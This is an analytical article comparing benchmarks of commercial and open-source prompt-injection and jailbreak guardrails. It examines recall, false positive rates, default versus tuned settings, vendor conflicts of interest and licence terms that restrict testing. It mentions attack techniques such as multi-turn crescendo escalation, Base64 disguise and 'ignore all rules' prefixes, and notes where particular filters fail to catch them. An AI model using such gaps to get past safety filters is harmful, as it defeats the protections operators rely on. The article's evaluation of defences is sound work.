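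Another setting controls whether the product blocks anything. Google and Check Point both offer a mode that records detections but lets the traffic through, and Google advises customers to start with it. In Check Point's version, the response's "flagged" field is always false, so a tester who relied on that field would measure a recall of zero.

### Wavestone's test of defaults and sensitivity levels

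The consultancy Wavestone tried both approaches in its *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*. It first ran a group of products in their "most default configuration" on a public set of prompts, about a third of them malicious. The filters from Amazon, Google and Microsoft all scored an F1 above 0.80. Amazon's caught the most attacks. Microsoft's Azure filter raised no false alarms, which, with its F1 score, implies that it caught at least two-thirds of the attacks.

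Three open-source tools did very badly. Guardrails AI and NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails flagged every prompt, which gives an F1 of 0.5 on a set that is one-third malicious. LLM Guard flagged none, which gives an F1 of zero. These results are unlikely to reflect what the tools can do. When Kuamr and colleagues tested NeMo Guardrails using the chatbot model GPT-4o mini to make the judgements, it scored 0.978 on one set of attacks and 0.986 on one set of ordinary prompts. NeMo Guardrails is more a toolkit for building filters than a finished filter, and Wavestone itself recommends it to customers who need advanced customisation. A test on default settings is of little use to those customers, though it is relevant to anyone who hoped to use the tool without configuring it.

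Wavestone then tested the three cloud filters with Promptfoo, a program that generates attacks automatically. Each filter blocked between 95% and 97% of the attack prompts. The testers also ran Amazon's and Google's filters at each sensitivity level. At higher levels, the filters caught more attacks but also blocked a larger share of harmless prompts, as expected. Even at the lowest levels, they stopped most of the attacks and did better than Azure's filter.

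That last result suggests that the attacks were fairly easy. If Azure blocked at least 95% of them and the rivals' lowest settings did better on the same attacks, a stricter setting could gain only a few percentage points. The invented detector behaves the same way when attacks are easier to recognise. With an average attack score of 4 instead of 2, recall is 95% at a false positive rate of 1% and 99.7% at 10%. The sensitivity level hardly matters for obvious attacks, so the lenient setting is the better choice for them because it blocks fewer customers. Wavestone's text doesn't show how many fewer, since it gives no false positive rate for any level. Its test also doesn't establish that the sensitivity level hardly matters for attacks that are harder to recognise.

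### GuardionAI's leaderboard

The same three cloud vendors' filters did far worse in a test by GuardionAI, which sells the guardrail ModernGuard. In March 2026, GuardionAI's *Prompt Security Leaderboard* gave ModernGuard an F1 score twice that of its nearest rival. It ranked four other products, including Lakera Guard, fifth to eighth without showing any scores for them. GuardionAI calls its benchmarks "independent" in *Agent Security Benchmark*, an overview of its testing programme.

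The leaderboard gives recall, precision and the false positive rate for each product it scored, which is more than many sellers publish and enough to recalculate the ranking. Precision depends on the share of attacks among the test prompts, so a reader can calculate that share from the three figures. It is between 55% and 59%, depending on the product. Rounding cannot explain the whole spread, so the products may not all have returned results for the same prompts.

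Because the set contains so many attacks, F1 favors filters that flag many prompts. A filter that flagged every prompt would score an F1 of about 0.73 and place second, well ahead of Azure. Raucle, which runs an open benchmark of guardrails, includes a filter like this in its own table to show readers how little a high F1 may mean.

Recall and the false positive rate do not depend on the mix, so they can be carried over to traffic with fewer attacks. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and base rate *b*:

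F1 = 2 × *r* × *b* ÷ (*b* + *r* × *b* + *f* × (1 − *b*))

| Product | Recall | False positive rate | F1 on the leaderboard | F1 with 1% attacks | F1 with 0.1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModernGuard (GuardionAI) | 84.6% | 16.3% | 0.863 | 0.094 | 0.010 |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 27.9% | 2.4% | 0.430 | 0.153 | 0.022 |
| Google Model Armor | 10.7% | 4.7% | 0.187 | 0.037 | 0.004 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 5.7% | 0.3% | 0.108 | 0.084 | 0.028 |

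Azure ranks first when one request in 100 is an attack, and Amazon ranks first when one in 1,000 is. ModernGuard ranks first only when attacks make up more than about 4% of traffic. A company under sustained attack could reach that level, but most customer-service chatbots are likely to receive a far smaller share.

The recalculation assumes that the harmless prompts in the test resemble ordinary traffic. GuardionAI describes its attacks, which cover 30 categories and three methods, but not its harmless prompts. If those prompts were difficult borderline cases, all four products would raise fewer false alarms in practice, and ModernGuard would gain the most from the correction.

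Another, more basic objection to using the new ranking as a buying guide is that F1 does not account for how much harm a missed attack would do. In 100,000 requests with 1,000 attacks, ModernGuard catches 567 more attacks than Azure's filter and raises about 13,760 more false alarms, or 24 for each extra attack caught. A bank whose chatbot can move money might accept that trade-off. If only 100 of the requests were attacks, there would be about 245 more false alarms for each extra attack caught, and fewer customers would accept that.

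### How much of the lead comes from the setting?

ModernGuard might lead because it is a better detector or because it runs at a more aggressive setting. Under the bell-curve assumption, the two can be separated. The distance *d* between the average scores of attacks and harmless prompts, measured in standard deviations, is

*d* = z(recall) − z(false positive rate)

where z is the inverse of Φ. ModernGuard's distance comes out at 2.0, the same as that of the better invented detector. Azure's is 1.4, Amazon's 1.2 and Google's 0.4.

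These distances give an estimate of each product's recall at other thresholds. At ModernGuard's false positive rate of 16.3%, Azure's recall would be about 66%, Amazon's 57% and Google's 29%. ModernGuard's lead over Azure would shrink from 57 percentage points to 19, and its lead over Amazon from 79 to 28. The difference in settings could therefore account for roughly two-thirds of both gaps. At Azure's false positive rate of 2.4%, ModernGuard would still catch about 51% of the attacks, compared with Azure's 28%. GuardionAI may well have the best detector for these attacks, and a stricter threshold would let it lead when attacks are rare too.

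This is a rough estimate. Real scores may not follow bell curves of equal width, and Amazon's false positive rate of 0.3% may come from only a handful of false alarms. Azure's customers also cannot get the predicted 66%, because Prompt Shields has no threshold to adjust. The estimate is mainly useful for judging how seriously to take the raw gap.

GuardionAI states that it set all products to "medium to medium-high sensitivity thresholds", which it calls the most common settings in production. That description fits the products badly. Prompt Shields has no medium setting. Google recommends Medium as the starting point for prompt attacks, so Model Armor may have run at its recommended setting. Setting Amazon's prompt-attack filter to Medium would have made it less sensitive than the console default that Turbot reports. The leaderboard does not give each product's exact setting, but Amazon's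 very low recall and false positive rate are what one would expect from a lenient one.

Some of Google's low score may be due to information that Model Armor lacks, which no sensitivity level can make up for. GuardionAI's tests include "crescendo" attacks, conversations that begin harmlessly and escalate over several turns. Google Cloud warns that Model Armor examines each prompt and response separately and keeps no conversation history. Model Armor also does not decode text in formats such as Base64, a common way of disguising an attack.

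### Which setting is fair?

One reason to test products at their default settings is that many customers never change them. A small company with no security staff will probably switch the product on and leave the settings alone, so a test of the defaults shows how the product performs as that company uses it. Defaults also limit the tester's discretion. A tester who must use them cannot quietly configure one product more carefully than another, and readers can check the settings against the documentation, at least where it gives a single answer.

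But sellers choose their defaults for different reasons. Check Point ships its strictest level so that new customers start out protected, and expects them to adjust it afterwards. Google advises customers to start with lenient filters and tighten them carefully if protection proves insufficient. A test at default settings penalises Check Point for false alarms and Google for missed attacks, even if their detectors are equally good. A test containing only attacks would make Check Point look excellent because it would not measure false alarms. Makers who ship lenient settings to avoid blocking customers do worst in tests that emphasise recall, which are the tests sellers most often publish.

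Most of these sellers do not expect a serious customer to keep the default. Microsoft says the protections for each AI agent should be tailored to its purpose, "not applied as a single default". Lakera says teams introducing its product usually run a default policy without blocking anything, then block leniently, and only later raise the sensitivity. Check Point's simulator shows what share of a customer's traffic, over up to 30 days, each level from L1 to L4 would have flagged. Because attacks are rare in most traffic, that share is close to the false positive rate. Customers can therefore use it to find a level with a tolerable number of false positives, but they can learn almost nothing from it about recall.

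A tuned test better shows what a product can do for a customer who tunes it, and it avoids absurd results like those of the kit-like tools in Wavestone's first round. But tuning takes work, and vendors know how to tune their own products better than their rivals'. Products also differ in how finely they can be adjusted. Fiddler gives a continuous score, Lakera Guard has four levels, and Prompt Shields can only be turned on or off. A tuned test would therefore partly reward finer control rather than better detection.

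Tuning on the test's own prompts, as Fiddler may have done, is worse still. Constellation Network's *Gate AI on the Public Prompt-Injection Leaderboard* rejects the practice for the company's own detector, Gate AI. Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset would have raised its F1 scores by a few points, the company estimates, but it prefers "the numbers a buyer can ship with". Constellation Network has a product to sell, and the remark flatters it, but the argument is sound. A customer's traffic does not arrive sorted by dataset. Check Point's product shows where unlimited tuning could lead, since customers can add exact texts to a list that the guardrail always flags. A vendor who had seen the test could put every attack on the list and score a perfect recall. (Check Point recommends the lists only as a temporary fix.)

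Behind the dispute lies the fact that the best setting depends on the customer. For the invented detector, with attacks averaging 2, the threshold that minimises the expected cost is

*t* = 1 + ½ × ln((1 − *b*) ÷ (*b* × *k*))

where *b* is the base rate and *k* is the cost of a missed attack divided by the cost of a false alarm. Suppose one request in 1,000 is an attack. If a miss costs 100 times as much as a false alarm, the best threshold is 2.15, which gives a false positive rate of 1.6% and recall of 44%. If a miss costs 1,000 times as much, the best threshold is 1.0, with a false positive rate of 16% and recall of 84%. The second operating point is almost exactly ModernGuard's. GuardionAI's setting would thus suit a customer with very expensive failures and cheap false alarms, and a shop that loses a sale whenever its chatbot refuses an honest question would want something much closer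 to the first. Neither customer can learn much from a test at a single setting, whether the tester chose the default, a tuned value or, like GuardionAI, something in between.

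## Tests by outsiders, and what stops them from testing

Testers who don't sell a guardrail have less reason to pick settings that favour one. But few such testers have published results for commercial products, and each could test only a small share of the products on the market.

### The Edinburgh test

In August 2024, Palit and Woods looked for guardrails through search engines, code-sharing sites, social media and conference programmes, and asked chatbots for suggestions. Of the 13 tools they found, four were open source and free to download. For the nine proprietary ones they had to ask for access. Only four of the nine vendors offered free trials, and the published results cover seven tools: the four open-source ones plus Lakera Guard, Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and Calypso AI Moderator. (The paper's list of limitations counts four proprietary tools, but the result tables contain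 three.)

The 500 test prompts, 379 of them malicious, targeted four imaginary applications: a French translator, a finance assistant with access to bank details, a tool that turns questions into database commands, and a general chatbot. Each application had a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model. The tools classified every prompt twice, first alone and then with the system prompt in front of it. In a third test, they classified 662 prompts from a public collection by the company Deepset, 263 of them malicious. Each cell below gives recall, then the false positive rate.

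| Tool | Prompt alone | With system prompt | Deepset prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 50% / 6% | 71% / 14% | 71% / 1% |
| Azure Prompt Shield | 36% / 7% | 48% / 7% | 39% / 0% |
| Calypso AI Moderator | 30% / 8% | 32% / 10% | 44% / 7% |
| LLM Guard | 60% / 12% | 56% / 36% | 41% / 1% |
| Vigil | 52% / 9% | 42% / 4% | 45% / 1% |
| LangKit (similarity scanner) | 22% / 10% | 45% / 15% | 54% / 19% |
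| Rebuff | 84% / 68% | Timed out | 76% / 29% |

Every tool that caught more than 71% of the attacks also flagged more than a quarter of the harmless prompts. Rebuff caught the most attacks, but it took 29 seconds per prompt in the first test, compared with less than a tenth of a second for Lakera. When the system prompts made its input longer, it took several minutes per prompt, so the researchers stopped testing it.

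Adding the system prompt raised Lakera's recall from 0.50 to 0.71, or from about 190 attacks to 269. It also raised the false positive rate from 0.06 to 0.14, or from seven false alarms to 17. The bell-curve estimate that separated detection from settings on GuardionAI's leaderboard gives a distance of 1.6 between attacks and harmless prompts, with or without the system prompt. So the extra text seems to have worked like a lower threshold, making Lakera flag more prompts of both kinds without making it much better at telling them apart. Azure improved, catching about 44 more attacks with one more false alarm, which raises its distance from 1.2 to 1.4. LLM Guard caught fewer attacks, and its false alarms rose from 15 to 44.

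A plausible explanation is that including the system prompt can both help and hinder detection. It provides useful context, since a request to list bank balances looks odd when sent to a translator. But a tool that processes the system prompt as part of the user's message may mistake the developer's instructions for an attack. Lakera's service now accepts messages in the chat format used by OpenAI, according to API Evangelist. That format labels the developer's text and the user's text separately, so a tester can now supply the context with less risk of this error.

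The Deepset prompts produced far fewer false alarms for most tools. Palit and Woods think that the Deepset attacks are simpler and that many vendors may have trained on the collection, which has been public for years. Results on it are weak evidence of how well a tool detects new attacks.

The researchers name Lakera Guard and LLM Guard as the best tools overall, a choice based on judgement as well as measurement. In the first test, LLM Guard, Vigil and Rebuff all had a higher F1 than Lakera, but the researchers preferred Lakera for its precision, speed and low false positive rate. A company with mostly harmless traffic would probably agree. The researchers also praise Lakera for giving them free access, though they had no product of their own to promote.

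The paper appeared in May 2025 and covers tools from the summer of 2024. Lakera and CalypsoAI have since changed owners and LLM Guard has lost its maintainer, so the table is a poor guide for buyers in late 2026. Palit and Woods suggest repeating the test at intervals, partly to learn whether vendors train their products on the prompts that testers send them.

### CeSIA's two tests

The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a research centre in Paris, has published two comparisons whose conclusions differ. For the first, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, tested five guardrails against six general chatbot models in January and February 2025. They told each chatbot model to answer 1 if a prompt was harmful and 0 if it was benign. Lakera Guard was the only closed commercial product among the five guardrails. The score combined three rates:

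score = ¼ × recall on plain harmful prompts + ¼ × recall on jailbreaks + ½ × (1 − false positive rate)

A filter that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5. All six chatbot models scored higher than all five guardrails. GPT-4 scored 0.926, NVIDIA's NeMo 0.820 and Lakera 0.810. Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse takes general ability, which small specialised filters lack.

Two features of the test helped the chatbots. GPT-4 assigned the first labels to the prompts, and human reviewers then checked the borderline and harmful ones. The researchers concede that this may have given GPT-4 a slight advantage. Some of the guardrails were also tested on prompts they were not built to catch. LLM Guard caught about 80% of the jailbreaks but under 1% of the plain harmful questions. (Two column headings in the main results table appear to be swapped, but the breakdown by category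 shows which figure is which.) A jailbreak detector would not be expected to flag "How to build a bomb?", which contains no trick. The researchers defend the choice by saying that a filter in real use meets every kind of misuse. That is a fair argument about what a customer needs, but it means the ranking partly reflects how many kinds of misuse each product is built to detect.

The second comparison, *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), covered 33 systems from 17 developers. The researchers had a grant from the UK AI Security Institute and declare no competing interests. They tested dedicated jailbreak detectors only on attacks. The content moderation test used 1,100 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. Alibaba's free Qwen3Guard came first, catching 94.9% of the harmful prompts with no false alarms. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the best chatbot model, caught 93.5%, and IBM's Granite Guardian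 caught 93.1%. The specialised filters as a group were about five times faster. The 2025 conclusion no longer held for content moderation.

The reversal is partly due to newer products and partly to which products the researchers chose to test. In 2025 they left out any guardrail that GuardBench had already covered, which excluded IBM's family of guardrails. The one content-moderation model they added as a check, Meta's Llama Guard 4, caught only 70% of the harmful prompts in the 2026 test, near the bottom of the table. A different choice of specialised filters could have softened the first paper's conclusion considerably.

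The chatbots also did better on jailbreaks. GPT-5.2 caught about 90% with a false positive rate of 16%. Lakera Guard caught 95.3% but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. It was running its default policy, which is the strictest level the product offers. The harmless prompts were ordinary requests written as jailbreaks, such as an everyday question preceded by an order to ignore all rules. Waibl and colleagues label prompts by intent, so they count flagging one of these as a false positive. However, a security team might well want to know that somebody is trying out jailbreaks, even on a harmless question, and Check Point's definition of an attack covers some of these prompts.

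Neither point fully explains why Lakera also flagged 20% of the 300 plainly harmless requests, or about 61, when most of the other systems flagged fewer than three. Some of those alarms could come from the detectors for personal data and unfamiliar links, which the default policy also switches on. Lakera caught 95.6% of prompt injections with 14.4% false alarms, while PIGuard, a free detector, caught 92.1% with 0.3% false alarms.

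The researchers also found a bias unrelated to money. In an early run, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of the other systems. A modified Mistral model had written many of the test prompts. After the researchers had another model paraphrase those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, and no other system's score changed much. They suspect that it had scored higher because the prompts were in the style of a related model. They cannot rule out a similar effect for Anthropic's models, because Claude Haiku 4.5 helped select the prompts and caught 77% of the machine-written ones but only 58% of the others.

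Even careful outside testers need a rule for turning a product's outputs into verdicts. Anthropic's service sometimes stops a request before the model gives a verdict, and Waibl and colleagues count such a stop as a block. Under that rule, Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a false positive rate of 14.4% on the jailbreak sets, but leaving the stops out would lower it to 3.5%.

Results like these go out of date quickly. Lakera's recall on harmful model outputs was 7.8 percentage points higher than in a run about six months earlier. Check Point may have improved the product, but the increase may instead come from changes in the test set-up, because the results for two freely downloadable models in the same test, ThinkGuard and ShieldGemma, changed by about nine points in opposite directions.

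### Outsiders with ties to vendors

*Inside AI Guardrails* (Sendín, June 2026) compares four products in Dutch, a language that few benchmarks cover. A filter trained mostly on English may take the Dutch word "hoe", which means "how", for an insult. Sendín is an engineer at ML6, a company that builds AI systems for businesses. ML6 assembled about 80,000 prompts, 37% of them harmful, and ran the products at "default or near-default" settings.

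| Product | Recall | False positive rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco AI Defense | 84.3% | 8.9% | 0.847 | 0.845 |
| Google Cloud Model Armor | 84.6% | 15.5% | 0.763 | 0.802 |
| Azure Content Safety and Prompt Shield | 63.8% | 10.9% | 0.776 | 0.700 |
| Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | 32.7% | 6.9% | 0.737 | 0.453 |

Cisco's lead is more robust than most. Its product caught practically as many attacks as Google's and raised about 3,300 fewer false alarms, so a difference in strictness cannot explain the gap between them. Cisco would also still lead if one request in 100 were an attack, with an F1 of 0.16, compared with about 0.10 for Azure and Google and 0.08 for Amazon.

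The size of the test is less reassuring than it looks, because ML6 created the dataset partly by varying the phrasing, and 100 versions of one request hold much less information than 100 different requests. Waibl and colleagues measured this effect in one of their own sets, which has 9,069 prompts but only 11 underlying requests. Its attacks give a recall rate only about as precise as roughly 150 unrelated attacks would, which is 1/53 of the number of attacks in the set. Sendín does not report how many distinct requests lie behind the 80,000 prompts, who labelled the prompts or exactly how each product was configured.

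ML6 sells none of the four products. However, the author's biography mentions "industry collaborations" through organisations that include Cisco, which makes the winning product. The biography does not explain what the collaboration involved or whether money changed hands, and the article does not mention business ties with any of the four vendors. The link is not evidence that anyone bent the results, but readers who want to rely on an outsider's neutrality need to know about it, and it appears only in the biography after the article.

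University benchmarks can also have conflicts of interest. *GUARDSET-X* (Kang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 guardrails on more than 100,000 examples drawn from the safety policies of eight fields, including finance, law and education. Most of the nine authors work at American universities, but two list Virtue AI, a guardrail company, as an affiliation. None of the 19 products comes from Virtue AI, so the paper does not rank the company's own filter first, as many vendor comparisons do. The company's interest could still have influenced the choice of research question, because the main finding, that existing guardrails have gaps in specialised fields, shows an opening for a newer vendor.

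Some of the gaps are due more to the test's subject matter than to the quality of the products. Azure Content Safety caught none of the harmful finance examples, while Amazon's guardrail caught 53% and the smaller of IBM's two models caught 86%. In the CeSIA test, Azure's filter caught 90% of hate speech and 93% of sexual content but only 7% of requests about hacking. It evidently covers only a few kinds of harm, so it was bound to score near zero on a test of financial fraud. Kang and colleagues have released their data and code, so rivals can check the labels and rerun the test.

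### Access and cost

The most common obstacle to outside testing is getting access to the product. Five of the nine proprietary vendors on the Edinburgh list (Arthur, Aim Security, Robust Intelligence, Lasso and Prompt Security) had no free trial. The two researchers contacted proprietary vendors for access, and several never answered. For some products, the researchers had so little technical documentation that they relied on press releases even to list the features.

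A free trial may still be too small to complete a test. Waibl and colleagues report that some free quotas do not cover a single pass through the prompts. They had planned five passes for every content filter, but completed only one with Azure's, on half of the material, and four with Lakera's on model outputs. They also report that two unnamed commercial guardrails "could not be reached" during the evaluation. The project's website, CeSIA's *BELLS O*, lists connections to Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and NeuralTrust's TrustGate among the software's features, but neither product appears in the published results.

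Running the prompts is cheap when a service has a public price. At the prices in the CeSIA paper, sending all 21,277 jailbreak and injection prompts to GPT-5.2 costs about $22. The main expenses are the subscriptions that some guardrail vendors require and the working time needed to write, label and check the prompts. Palit and Woods conclude that a complete test would take a larger research budget or a partner with enough standing to get vendors to take part. They suggest MITRE, a non-profit that already evaluates security products, though such test programmes have their own rules about whether a vendor can opt out.

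The vendors who stayed out of the Edinburgh test did not reply, so their reasons are unknown. A vendor could reasonably fear that a tester will misconfigure its product, as happened to the toolkits in Wavestone's first round, or grade it on a job it does not do, as CeSIA did with LLM Guard. It could also object that a published list of successful attacks is useful to attackers. A less respectable reason would be knowing that the product would do badly.

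### Contracts that restrict benchmarks

Some software licences forbid even paying customers to publish benchmark results, or to run benchmarks at all. Such a term is called a DeWitt clause, after the database researcher David DeWitt.

Mindgard's *End User License Agreement* forbids customers of the AI security company to "engage in competitive analysis or benchmarking" of its materials. The ban is broad, with no exception for academics or for tests that a customer keeps private. Another clause forbids attempts to "probe, scan or test the vulnerability of the Software". In a guardrail's license, that wording could rule out security tests even without the word "benchmarking", because such tests look for attacks that get through.

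Guide Labs' *Beta Services Agreement* bans users from carrying out the adversarial attacks described in a publication by NIST, the US standards institute. Guide Labs is an AI company but not a guardrail vendor. In a guardrail's licence, a term like this would stop outsiders from running the test, so they would have no results to publish. The agreement says its restrictions protect trade secrets. That reason fits the neighbouring bans on reverse engineering and copying much better than it would fit a ban on measuring recall, which reveals how well a product works but very little about how it works.

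AWS lets customers test its services and publish the results under two conditions, set out in section 1.8 of its service terms. The published results must include "all information necessary to replicate" the test. Customers must also agree that Amazon may test their products and publish the results, "irrespective of any restrictions on Benchmarks" in the customers' own terms.

The second condition is a reciprocal clause, which matters most to rival vendors. Suppose a start-up forbids benchmarks of its guardrail, then publishes a table in which it beats Amazon's. By running the test, the start-up has agreed that Amazon may benchmark its guardrail in return, so it can no longer use its ban against Amazon. A database blogger whose note appears on Hacklines compares the effect to copyleft, the licensing method that requires people who build on free software to share their work on the same terms.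 The blogger is not a lawyer and only wonders whether the clause would work this way. The clause also doesn't free third parties, such as universities, from the start-up's ban. Because a university sells no guardrail, it gives up nothing by accepting Amazon's terms.

The first condition sounds like a scientific requirement, and publishing all the prompts, labels and settings would have settled many of the doubts about the comparisons described so far. But it can create a problem for careful testers. Mariaccia and colleagues keep most of their prompts private so that vendors cannot train on them and nobody can misuse them. If they had tested Amazon's guardrail, they might have had to choose between keeping those prompts private and complying with the contract. Sellers seem less concerned about the condition. Fiddler and Enkrypt AI both published scores for Amazon's product without identifying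 their test prompts, which suggests that Amazon does not enforce the condition strictly.

A clause that bans benchmarking can deter testing even if the vendor never sues. A doctoral student or a small non-profit organisation that reads the clause will probably test another product instead, and readers of the resulting paper will not learn why the first one is missing.

### The products that nobody tests

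The outside tests keep returning to the same few commercial products.

| Test | Vendors of closed guardrails with published results |
|---|---|
| Palit and Woods | CalypsoAI, Lakera, Microsoft |
| Mariaccia and colleagues | Lakera |
| Kang and colleagues | Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| Sendín | Amazon, Cisco, Google, Microsoft |
| Waibl and colleagues | Lakera, Microsoft, OpenAI |

Prompt Security, Palo Alto Networks, Akamai, Cloudflare and Fortinet all sell guardrails, but none of them appears in the table. Open-source tools are over-represented because anyone can download them. Four of the 13 tools the Edinburgh researchers found were open-source, as were four of the seven they tested.

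How much missing products distort the results depends on why they are missing. In an invented example, nine products catch 50%, 55% and so on up to 90% of attacks, all with the same false positive rate. Their average is 70%. If only the vendors of the best four agree to a test, the published average is 82.5%, and a reader will overrate the market. The product that catches 75% comes last in the published table, although it is better than the five untested products. Its vendor may well refuse next time, which would leave the product that catches 80% in last place.

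If access depends on how a company sells, the bias may be much smaller. Microsoft and Lakera let customers sign up online and start sending requests, while other vendors sell to large companies through sales staff. That difference doesn't make either group's detectors better. Determining which explanation is closer to the truth would require results for the products missing from the published tests.

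The arrangement penalises vendors whose products outsiders can test. Anyone can now look up how often Lakera's default policy flags harmless requests. A buyer will find no such figures for a rival product that no outsider has tested, and may count their absence in the rival's favour.

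## Tests run by laboratories, and who pays for them

Test laboratories can get around the access problem in two ways. A vendor can hire the laboratory and hand over its product, or the laboratory can invite vendors to a comparison and buy the software of those that don't take part. F5 hired SecureIQLab, based in Austin, Texas, for a test in early 2026. The laboratory also planned a comparison of as many as 18 products, including those of Akamai, Cloudflare and the three other sellers that outside testers have missed. Vendors fund both kinds of test, paying before a commissioned test and after a comparison.

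### F5's commissioned test

F5 hired SecureIQLab to attack F5 AI Guardrails, the product it introduced after buying CalypsoAI. The laboratory ran 19,679 attacks in ten categories. According to F5 (2026), the product blocked 19,356 of them, which the company advertises as a security score of 98.36%. The score equals plain recall, the number of blocked attacks divided by the total across all categories, although the analyst firm KuppingerCole calls it a "composite efficacy score", which suggests some kind of weighting.

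| Category | Share blocked |
|---|---|
| Unsafe outputs | 95.7% |
| Excessive agency (an AI agent exceeding its permissions) | 98.68% |
| Leaks of sensitive data | 99.01% |
| Prompt injection | 99.33% |
| Harmful or biased content | 99.67% |
| Toxic outputs | 99.72% |
| Four other categories | Not on F5's public pages |
| All ten | 98.36% |

If the ten categories were the same size, the four without published scores would average about 97.9%. So F5 is probably not hiding a very low score, though a small category could have scored badly without changing the total much. Missing half the attacks in a category of 200 would lower the overall score by only half a percentage point.

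The guardrail's 98.36% is harder to judge because no competitor's score appears beside it. When SecureIQLab tested F5's web firewall two years earlier, its *Cloud WAAP F5 CyberRisk Report 2024* listed the firewall's 98.54% beside a group average of 85.50%, a lead of 13 percentage points. The three cloud filters Wavestone tested all blocked at least 95% of one set of machine-written attacks, while Amazon's filter caught fewer than 6% of the attacks on GuardionAI's leaderboard. F5's figure could be outstanding if the attacks were hard, or ordinary if they were easy.

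A second SecureIQLab test comes closer to having a baseline. The laboratory tested F5's web firewall with and without the guardrail behind it, using about 2,000 attacks and harmless requests, only some of them aimed at AI. According to F5, the firewall alone stopped 19% of the attacks on language models, and the two products together stopped 97%. So most of these attacks were not so crude that every security product would catch them. But a web firewall mainly looks for known patterns in web traffic, so beating it at recognising prompt injection is a low standard.

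The two tests also produced different results for prompt injection. F5's products blocked 99.33% of injections in the first test and 95% in the second. They therefore missed 0.67 per 100 attacks in the first and five in the second, more than seven times as many. F5 published both figures in the same announcement, but a buyer who saw only the first would expect far fewer attacks to get through than one who saw only the second.

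The score also doesn't measure how often the product blocks harmless requests. Under the bell-curve model used for GuardionAI's leaderboard, if F5's product separated attacks from harmless requests as well as ModernGuard did there (a distance of 2.0), recall of 98.36% would require a false positive rate of about 55%. If the attacks were easier to detect and the distance were 4.0, the rate would be about 3%. The first case is unlikely, because no company would keep a guardrail that blocked half of all harmless requests, but the published score cannot rule it out.

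F5's public pages on the test don't include the product's settings or its false positive rate. The company offers the full report through a download form. For the second test, F5 publishes a figure of 93.4% "false positive avoidance" for its web firewall, which presumably means the firewall blocked about one harmless request in 15. The company gives no such figure for the guardrail.

On its page about the commissioned test, F5 says the number of attacks ensures "breadth and statistical confidence". With 19,679 unrelated attacks, the 95% margin of error would be about ±0.2 percentage points. But attack sets this large usually contain many variations on the same requests. If this one were as repetitive as the set that Waibl and colleagues examined, where each attack carried 1/53 as much information as an unrelated one, the margin would be about ±1.3 points, which is still narrow. The larger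 uncertainty is whether the attacks resemble those that F5's customers face, and more attacks of the same kind would not reduce it.

F5 states that it had no part in designing or running the test. If so, its staff did not choose or label the attacks, which removes two of the main ways a seller can influence its own comparison. F5 still chose the laboratory and the product, and presumably could have withheld a poor result. F5's *Third-party testing* lists three SecureIQLab reports on its products, one of them about data storage. If SecureIQLab hopes for more work from F5, it has a reason not to disappoint the company, even if nobody at F5 mentions it.

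### From the test report to an analyst's white paper

KuppingerCole used the 98.36% in a 2026 white paper on how to evaluate guardrails. In its public summary, the firm complains that claims in this market "are rarely backed by reproducible testing" and proposes a framework that buyers can apply to any vendor, with F5's product as the worked example. The firm also cites F5's figure for how quickly attackers move through a network as evidence that guardrails are urgent. KuppingerCole tells buyers to insist on false positive rates, but its summary of the F5 example does not include one.

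Neither company names a sponsor on its page about the paper. F5 gives the paper away on its website, under the heading *KuppingerCole's AI guardrail playbook*. KuppingerCole does sell such work to vendors. On a vendor page in a development copy of its website, which still contains some filler text, it offers to analyse a product and "place it in a neutral context". It also sells vendors the right to distribute its reports. F5 may have paid for the whole paper, or only for permission to distribute it. The choice of example and the use of F5's data are consistent with sponsorship but don't prove it.

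F5 discloses that it hired the laboratory, but KuppingerCole's summary omits this and describes the work as "an independent third-party test regime". F5 has also advertised the result in its online copy of a white paper by NSS Labs, another laboratory. A buyer could therefore come across the same score through F5, KuppingerCole and NSS Labs, and mistake a single test commissioned by F5 for three pieces of evidence.

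### SecureIQLab's self-funded comparison

SecureIQLab filed a plan for its larger project with the standards body AMTSO in March 2026. The 18 candidates include F5, Check Point, Google and Palo Alto Networks, along with start-ups such as Lasso Security and Pillar Security. Amazon and Microsoft are not on the list, although many buyers already have access to one of their filters through their cloud provider. The comparison would therefore not tell those buyers whether a specialist product is worth the extra money.

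SecureIQLab chose vendor-recommended defaults over tuned settings. It planned to switch on all the relevant protections, add no rules of its own and disclose any departure from the defaults. Using the defaults can conflict with switching on all the relevant protections, because some products come with protections switched off, so the disclosures would matter. The timetable let vendors comment on the configuration before testing began, which should prevent the kind of failure the open-source toolkits suffered in Wavestone's first round.

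Eight of the 32 test scenarios measure false alarms, and several of those are harmless counterparts of attacks elsewhere in the plan.

| Attack scenario | Harmless counterpart |
|---|---|
| A user submits payment card data | A 16-digit number that is not a card number |
| An enormous prompt designed to exhaust the system | A long contract that a user wants summarised |
| An injection disguised by translation or encoding | An honest request that mixes several scripts |
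| The model produces a malicious system command | A user asks what a system command does |

This is a good design because a filter that blocks every long prompt will pass the oversized-prompt test but fail on the contract. The other harmless scenarios include ticket numbers that look like passwords and personnel policies that discuss harassment. However, none of the eight is a routine customer question.

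The scoring combines blocking and logging. A product earns 100% for an attack that it blocks and logs, 75% for one that it blocks without logging, 25% for one that it logs but lets through, and nothing for one that it neither blocks nor logs. If *a*, *b* and *c* are the shares of attacks with the first three outcomes:

score = 100 × *a* + 75 × *b* + 25 × *c*

A product that blocks every attack without logging any would score 75. A product that blocks and logs 70% of attacks, and logs the other 30% but lets them through, would score 70 + 7.5 = 77.5 and rank higher. A security team that investigates every incident might agree with that ranking, because unlogged blocking leaves it with nothing to investigate. A bank whose chatbot can move money would probably prefer the product that stops everything. Readers cannot calculate recall from the score, because a product that blocked every attack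 but logged only a tenth of them would also score 77.5.

F5's 98.36% matches the simple percentage of attacks blocked, so SecureIQLab may have scored the commissioned test differently from the comparison. If F5's guardrail is in the comparison, its two scores may not measure the same thing.

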